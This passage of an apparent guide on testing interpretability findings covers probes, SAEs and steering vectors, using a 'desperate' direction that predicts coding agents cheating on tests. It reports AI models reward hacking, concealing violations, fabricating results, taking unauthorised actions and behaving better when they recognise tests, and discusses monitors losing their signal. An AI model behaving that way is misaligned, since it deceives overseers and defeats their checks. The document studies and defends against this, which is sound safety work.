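Since then, medicine's rule has been to measure the outcome that matters rather than a stand-in. Suppose a developer finds that a high reading on a "desperate" direction predicts cheating on software tests, steers against that direction and confirms that the reading falls. The patients in CAST had passed the equivalent check. The developer still has to randomly assign coding jobs to the steered and unsteered models and count the cheating in each group. The count should include other harms, because the steered model may cheat less but hide more of its failures.

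### How far the comparison holds

Controls are much easier to run in a network than in any of these fields, so interpretability researchers have less excuse than brain imaging researchers for leaving them out. CAST needed about 1,500 patients to test these two drugs, and some of them died from the treatment. A researcher can ablate a direction in a network thousands of times, undo it each time and run the identical input again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says the field is well placed compared with other sciences because researchers can inspect the whole system and make whatever random versions they need.

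A standard correction removed the false result in the salmon study, but no such correction exists for non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the same evidence. For probes and SAEs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations count, for instance by limiting a probe's complexity. For ablations and circuits, it recommends more varied interventions. If several explanations still fit, it recommends reporting all of them.

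The greatest difference is what researchers can check their answers against. Researchers could count deaths in CAST, and PCAST's test sets had known sources. Some claims about networks can be checked just as firmly. Records show whether an agent cheated, so a developer can check an alarm's warnings or a steering vector's effect against them. Labels such as "words that start with S" are also easy to check. But nobody can look up whether a direction stands for the model's own desperation, for desperation in a character or for something without an English name. People and language models label features from the same passages, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

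Networks with planted features let researchers check a method against known answers, but they are simpler than real models or contain only what somebody thought to plant. A method that fails on them is suspect, but passing is only a minimum requirement, as it would have been on the microprocessor. Networks also change much faster than brains or hearts. A finding about the heart remains useful for decades, while a developer may replace a language model within months. Da Silva and colleagues found that steering methods work on some models and not on others, so the developer then has to repeat the tests.

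### When a rule of thumb is still worth using

Researchers in these fields still use most of the patterns, but for narrower purposes. Doctors still use premature heartbeats to help judge a patient's risk. Geneticists still use principal components to correct for ancestry in studies of disease. According to Popgen Ramblings, Novembre and Stephens expressly defended this use. Neuroscientists still use reverse inference to get ideas for experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its demands because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses.

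A quick check is worth using if it takes much less work than the full test. Suppose a team has 100 candidate features, of which 10 are what they seem, and a full test takes two hours. The quick check is to read each feature's top examples, which takes a minute per feature. If it passes 8 of the 10 good candidates and 18 of the 90 bad ones, the team has 26 full tests to run instead of 100. The total work falls from 200 hours to about 54, but the team misses two good features.

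To know those rates, the team has to compare the quick check with the full test regularly, including on some of the features that the quick check rejected. Otherwise it would never discover the two it lost. It also has to know where the quick check is unreliable. Reading top examples may work well enough for features that respond to single words but poorly for abstract ones, and rates measured on one model's dictionary may not apply to another's.

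An alarm for deception is hard to check often. Real cases are rare, and a missed one may never be discovered, so the developer gets almost no feedback on how often the alarm fails. A screening method that is reasonable for choosing which features to study can't justify relying on one of them to detect deception.

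## Setting a level of confidence and deciding what to build

The first step is to decide what the finding is for, because that determines which of the six claims have to hold. Few findings pass every test, but most uses don't require them to. A direction with a doubtful label can be good enough for choosing the next experiment, but not for telling a regulator that a model is safe.

### Which claims each use needs

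| Use | Readable | Labelled | Used | General | Specific | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Must hold | – | – | – | – | – |
| Debugging a failure | Helps | Helps | Must hold | – | – | – |
| One monitor among several | Must hold | Must hold | – | Must hold | – | – |
| Steering or editing a deployed model | – | Helps | Helps | Must hold | Must hold | – |
| Supporting a safety claim | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold | Must hold if the developer intervenes | Must hold |

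An interpretation of a direction only needs to beat a random baseline if it will be used as a hypothesis, because the next experiment will expose a mistake. A developer who is debugging a model needs evidence that the model used the direction on the prompts where the model failed. What the direction does on other prompts doesn't matter, and the developer soon learns whether the explanation led to a working fix.

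A direction used for monitoring has to track the right concept on the inputs it will receive in deployment. The model doesn't need to use the direction itself, as in the house-size example. For steering, it matters most that the effect holds on new inputs and that other behaviour doesn't change. Steering can be acceptable even if it works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although knowing the normal pathway gives some reason to expect the effect to persist.

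A safety claim needs the most evidence. A consistently low reading on a deception direction is weak evidence that an agent is not deceiving its users if the model can also represent deception along a second direction. No test can prove that there is no other such direction, so a safety claim should also rest on other kinds of evidence.

Gupta and colleagues propose a similar scale for research on human-like misbehaviour such as deception. Evidence of what a model does is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation. Evidence that the behaviour causes harm in realistic conditions strengthens the case for restricting deployment. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, needs causal evidence from interventions and tests of rival explanations.

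### Updating confidence after a test

Bayes' theorem, applied above to activity in Broca's area, works for test results too. In terms of odds, it becomes:

odds after = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if it is false)

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher is 30% confident that a direction is general, perhaps because about three in ten similar directions turned out to be general.

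1. The starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.
2. The direction passes a test on held-out examples from its own dataset. Good directions pass this test 95% of the time and bad ones 80%, because the held-out examples share the dataset's quirks. The ratio is 1.19, so the odds rise to 0.51 and the confidence to 34%.
3. The direction then passes a test on a domain that played no part in training. Good directions pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. The ratio is 4, so the odds rise to 2.04 and the confidence to 67%.

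Passing the first test barely raises the confidence, but failing would have lowered it from 30% to 10%. Easy tests are useful for rejecting bad directions early, but passing one is very little evidence that a direction is good.

The result depends heavily on the pass rates, which researchers rarely know. If 40% of bad directions passed the second test, the final figure would be 50% instead of 67%. Researchers can best estimate these rates by running the test on directions they already know to be good or bad, such as planted ones.

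*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same approach for comparing whole explanations and suggests choosing the next experiment by how much it would reduce uncertainty. Heuer's rule covers the limiting case, in which the evidence fits both explanations equally well and the ratio is 1.

### Tests that repeat each other

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the tests are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose the researcher adds a second new domain, and both new domains contain instructions to deceive. A bad direction that passed the first by detecting the instruction will probably pass the second in the same way. The right ratio for the second domain considers only directions that passed the first:

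P(pass B if true and passed A) / P(pass B if false and passed A)

If these probabilities are 95% and 80%, the confidence rises from 67% to 71%. Using the ratio of 4 again would give 89%.

Even the original two tests overlap, because a direction that works in a new domain would almost always have worked on held-out examples from its own dataset. If it always did, the held-out test would add no information, and the right figure would be 63%.

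Tests can also depend on each other if the same or similar scorers judge the results. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* raises this concern about one of Anthropic's safety assessments. The models that evaluated Claude came largely from Claude's own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Before counting a second test as new evidence, a researcher should be able to name a way a bad finding could pass the first test but fail the second.

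Most uses of a direction require several claims to be true at once. Suppose a team is 90% confident that a direction is readable, 80% that its label fits and 67% that it is general. The probability that all three claims are true can't exceed 67%. It is 48% if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 37% (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.67 − 2) if they are not. More testing of the label would not raise the upper limit, so the next test should target generality.

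### How much confidence is enough

The confidence a decision requires depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting on a correct finding brings a benefit B and acting on a wrong one brings a loss C, acting is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a team wants to add an alarm that sends suspicious jobs to a human reviewer. A working alarm would be worth 10 units and a useless one would waste 1 unit of the reviewer's time, so the team needs to be only about 9% confident that all the claims the alarm depends on are true. If the alarm would instead replace an existing monitor, a working one might save 1 unit and a useless one might lose 20, so the team would need to be about 95% confident. If the team is 48% confident, it should add the alarm and keep the monitor.

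One objection to demanding strong evidence is that delay can be dangerous. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that calls for more evidence have delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They argue that weak evidence can still justify monitoring, outside evaluation and incident reporting, as long as nobody describes it as settled.

### Writing the claim with its limits

"The 'desperate' direction detects when the agent is about to cheat" leaves out nearly everything another team would need to know. A usable version might contain the following, again with invented results:

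| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and place | Version 2.1 of the agent, layer 40, highest reading in each job |
| Inputs | English coding jobs of up to 20 exchanges |
| Effect size | AUROC of 0.84 for jobs with later cheating (95% interval 0.79–0.88); the best of 100 random directions reached 0.60 |
| At the alarm threshold | Catches 40% of cheating and flags 1% of honest jobs |
| Worst case | AUROC of 0.61 on data analysis |
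| Remaining rival | "The task is going badly" predicts the same readings |
| Not tested | Longer jobs, other languages, other versions |

The wording should go no further than the evidence. These results would support "the reading tends to rise before cheating", but not "the agent cheats because it is desperate".

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If they considered only a short list of explanations, they should report the list as an assumption. For example, a search over 171 emotion words will always return an emotion as the best match, even if the model represents something else.

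### Recording predictions before testing

A researcher who sees the result before deciding how to judge it can usually find a reason why it supports the claim. Mahale's study of circuits shows how to prevent this. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and thresholds and wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale also kept a separate log of every departure from the plan, with its date and whether it came before or after seeing the affected result. When one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, Mahale left it out and reported the failure instead of repairing the code.

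A test planned in advance can still be a poor one. In Mahale's planned comparison, statements derived from discovered circuits disagreed more often than those derived from random circuits (73% against 68%), which made the search look worse than chance. This happened because large random circuits touch every component, so they all produce the same statement. The equal-size comparison described earlier avoids this problem.

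Mahale also set a rule that evidence is good enough to file with a regulator if at least a set share of all reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion. The loosest version of the rule required 80%, and the circuits reached 41%. A team could adopt the same rule for its own circuits, but the rule measures only agreement, so a method that always makes the same mistake would pass.

A one-page test plan is enough for a single direction. It should give the expected result of each test if the claim is true and if it is false, the pass mark, the reasons for excluding data, and the decision that will follow. A test isn't worth running if no possible result would lower the team's confidence.

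### When to test again

A deployed alarm or steering vector can stop working without any visible failure. These changes should trigger a retest:

| Change | What may go wrong | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The concept may have moved to another direction or layer | Recompute the direction and repeat the main tests |
| New users or tasks | Inputs may leave the tested range, and the concept may become rarer | Label a random sample of the alarm's firings |
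| Longer conversations | The reading may reverse, as the factuality direction did in Gemma | Repeat the test at the new length |
| Training that rewards low readings | The model may keep the behaviour and lose the signal | Compare readings with independent records of behaviour |
| A jump or fall in the firing rate | The inputs or the model may have changed | Review both flagged and unflagged cases |

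Testing on a schedule is also useful, since some changes go unnoticed. A team could insert a few known cases of cheating into the traffic every month and count how many the alarm catches. The inserted cases need updating too, because an alarm can keep catching old forms of cheating while missing new ones.

### What developers do with internal evidence

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic describes using SAE features to search training transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. The team chose concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find features for them. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the team removed groups in which the model was only reading about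 the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

In one case, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched for files related to how its task was scored. The reviewers could see the search in the transcript, so the finding did not depend on the feature's label.

This is a sensible use of uncertain features because people check the flagged transcripts. The number flagged means little by itself. If the new transcripts resembled the calibration set, about 1% would pass each feature's threshold, and with 50 unrelated features, about 40% would pass at least one. Manual review also misses cases where no feature fired. Anthropic says it fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never used feature activations directly as a training signal, which reduces the risk that training would teach the model to hide the signal.

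Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) tries to infer the model's motives. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written description. An investigator based on Claude looked for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written. People then reviewed the resulting groups of behaviours.

In one example, the model had no tools for running code but claimed that one strategy had won "in my runs". According to the descriptions of its activations, it had never run the simulation and was inventing the result. The transcript shows that the claim was false. It is harder to establish whether the model knew this, because the activations also contain information about the missing tools, and the system that writes the descriptions could have inferred the fabrication from that. A stronger test would be to change that part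 of the activation and check whether the false claim disappears.

Anthropic found ten patterns of this kind, including cases in which the model apparently represented its situation as a test and took an unauthorised action anyway. It concluded that the patterns were consistent with earlier models and did not indicate significant misalignment. Anthropic reported no error rate for the descriptions and no comparison with random activations or ordinary transcripts. It analysed only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The analysis is therefore useful for understanding problems that monitoring had found, but it is weak evidence that the final model has no others.

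Anthropic warned in April that a related method can invent details. The company considered a concept well supported if the descriptions mentioned it consistently, especially at several tokens. But activations at neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so several mentions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests.

### Steering against awareness of tests

Developers have also used steering to check their behavioural tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

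The result shows that the original 0% could not be accepted without further testing. The 8% doesn't measure behaviour in ordinary use either, because steering may have removed more than awareness of being tested. It also needs the usual comparison with random directions of equal length.

A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the label matters. Suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggested that the model may be less safe in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect it in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this should not be hard to test. One way would be to collect realistic misuse attempts and check whether the direction is active on them and whether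 the unsteered model refuses.

### A rival account of the emotion vectors

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a different explanation for Anthropic's results with emotion vectors. Anthropic says the model has internal representations that work somewhat like emotions and influence its behaviour. Peiris proposes that the model instead represents its situation, such as having few options left or being watched. A vector built from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation because people describe situations in emotional language.

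Both accounts predict that the "desperate" reading will rise when an agent is stuck and fall when it finds a way out, including by cheating. Peiris points to some results that seem to fit the second account better. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented a false proof. It had completed the work but achieved nothing. In another experiment, steering towards negative emotions and steering towards a "perfectionist" personality both made the model more careful, although perfectionism is not an emotion.

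These results don't settle the matter. People also feel satisfied with wrong answers. A representation can influence a model's choices without affecting its tone, so desperation could have caused the cheating even though steering towards it didn't make the model sound desperate, as Peiris argues it should have. The situational account can also explain almost any result, because nobody has listed the situations in advance and a suitable one can be chosen afterwards.

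Peiris proposes comparing the two kinds of evidence on the same episodes. The Mythos Preview system card reports them as follows:

| Type of episode | Emotion vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes |
| Concealing a violation | No | Yes |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Yes | No |

If the emotion readings stayed flat during concealment while features for "avoiding suspicion" were active, an emotion-based alarm would miss some of the behaviour that matters most. Desperation could still play a part in cheating after failure, which is a different type of episode.

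A more direct test would separate emotion from situation. Researchers could write stories about calm people who have no options left and desperate people who still have many. They could then compute one direction for desperation and another for having no options, and compare how well each predicts cheating on new coding jobs. Ablating each direction in turn would show which one the model depends on. Until someone runs this test, a developer can try the "desperate" alarm on agents that are stuck, but should not expect it to detect concealment.

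### What the research should aim for

The tests a researcher considers worthwhile depend partly on what interpretability is for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues for judging methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks where success would indicate progress towards a real safety goal. The DeepMind team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. The team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the SAEs reconstructed activations, but later found that these scores were a poor guide to whether SAEs were useful. It had also predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would generalise better to new data, but this turned out to be largely false.

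The team's leader, Neel Nanda, once hoped to understand networks completely. By his 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he thought the most ambitious version of that goal was probably dead. The team does not say that others should stop pursuing it.

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the pragmatic approach but points out that it gives researchers no way to notice when a proxy task stops tracking the real goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs random baselines and margins of error as much as any other measure does.

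Other researchers still want to find the underlying mechanisms. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability tools by a chosen downstream metric. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one commenter argues that major discoveries usually come from curiosity and that nobody could have predicted their applications. Another replies that most progress comes from small steps. The argument for curiosity is a good reason to fund open-ended research, but not a reason for a developer to rely on a circuit before testing it.

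Some critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability is worthwhile at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) call its returns "roughly nonexistent". They cite a study that took months to explain how DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model does one task, and the explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. They also argue that nobody can summarize terabytes of weights in a paragraph without leaving out the rare cases in which failures are most dangerous.

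The argument about rare cases is strong against a safety claim that rests on a simplified circuit, but weaker against debugging or monitoring, where a tool can be useful without explaining the whole model. The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came after their article, is a fair counterexample to "roughly nonexistent". They prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. This avoids tracing every component, but it often relies on directions in activation space, so it needs the same tests of labels, new inputs and side effects.

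### Comparing with the simplest alternative

A finding can be correct and still not be worth using. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and trying something more complex only when they fail. The right comparison depends on the use:

| Use | Simplest alternative | What the finding has to add |
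|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Reading transcripts | Ideas the transcripts do not suggest |
| Debugging | Changing one part of the prompt at a time | A cause that prompt changes do not reveal |
| Monitoring | A language model that reads the agent's output | Cases that the reader misses |
| Steering or editing | A better prompt | A larger effect, or fewer side effects |
| Safety claim | Behavioural tests in realistic settings | Evidence about situations the tests cannot create |

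Prompting is a hard baseline to beat. In the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, it produced personas more reliably than steering did and kept the answers more relevant. Internal methods are easier to justify when the simple method has a known weakness. For example, behavioural tests could not measure Sonnet 4.5's behaviour properly because the model recognised that they were tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasises that even then, simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

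How much a monitor overlaps with other monitors matters more than its overall detection rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats on 100 jobs. A language model that reads the agent's output catches 70 of them, and the "desperate" alarm catches 40. If the language model also catches 35 of those 40, the alarm adds only 5 cases. If it catches only 15 of them, the alarm adds 25 cases with the same detection rate.

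The alarm also adds false positives, so a fair comparison allows the language model the same number of extra ones. If the alarm would flag another 50 honest jobs, the team should lower the language model's threshold until it also flags 50 more, then count how many more cheating jobs it catches. If it catches 10 more, an alarm that adds 5 isn't worth building, but one that adds 25 is, even if nobody has settled whether the direction represents desperation.
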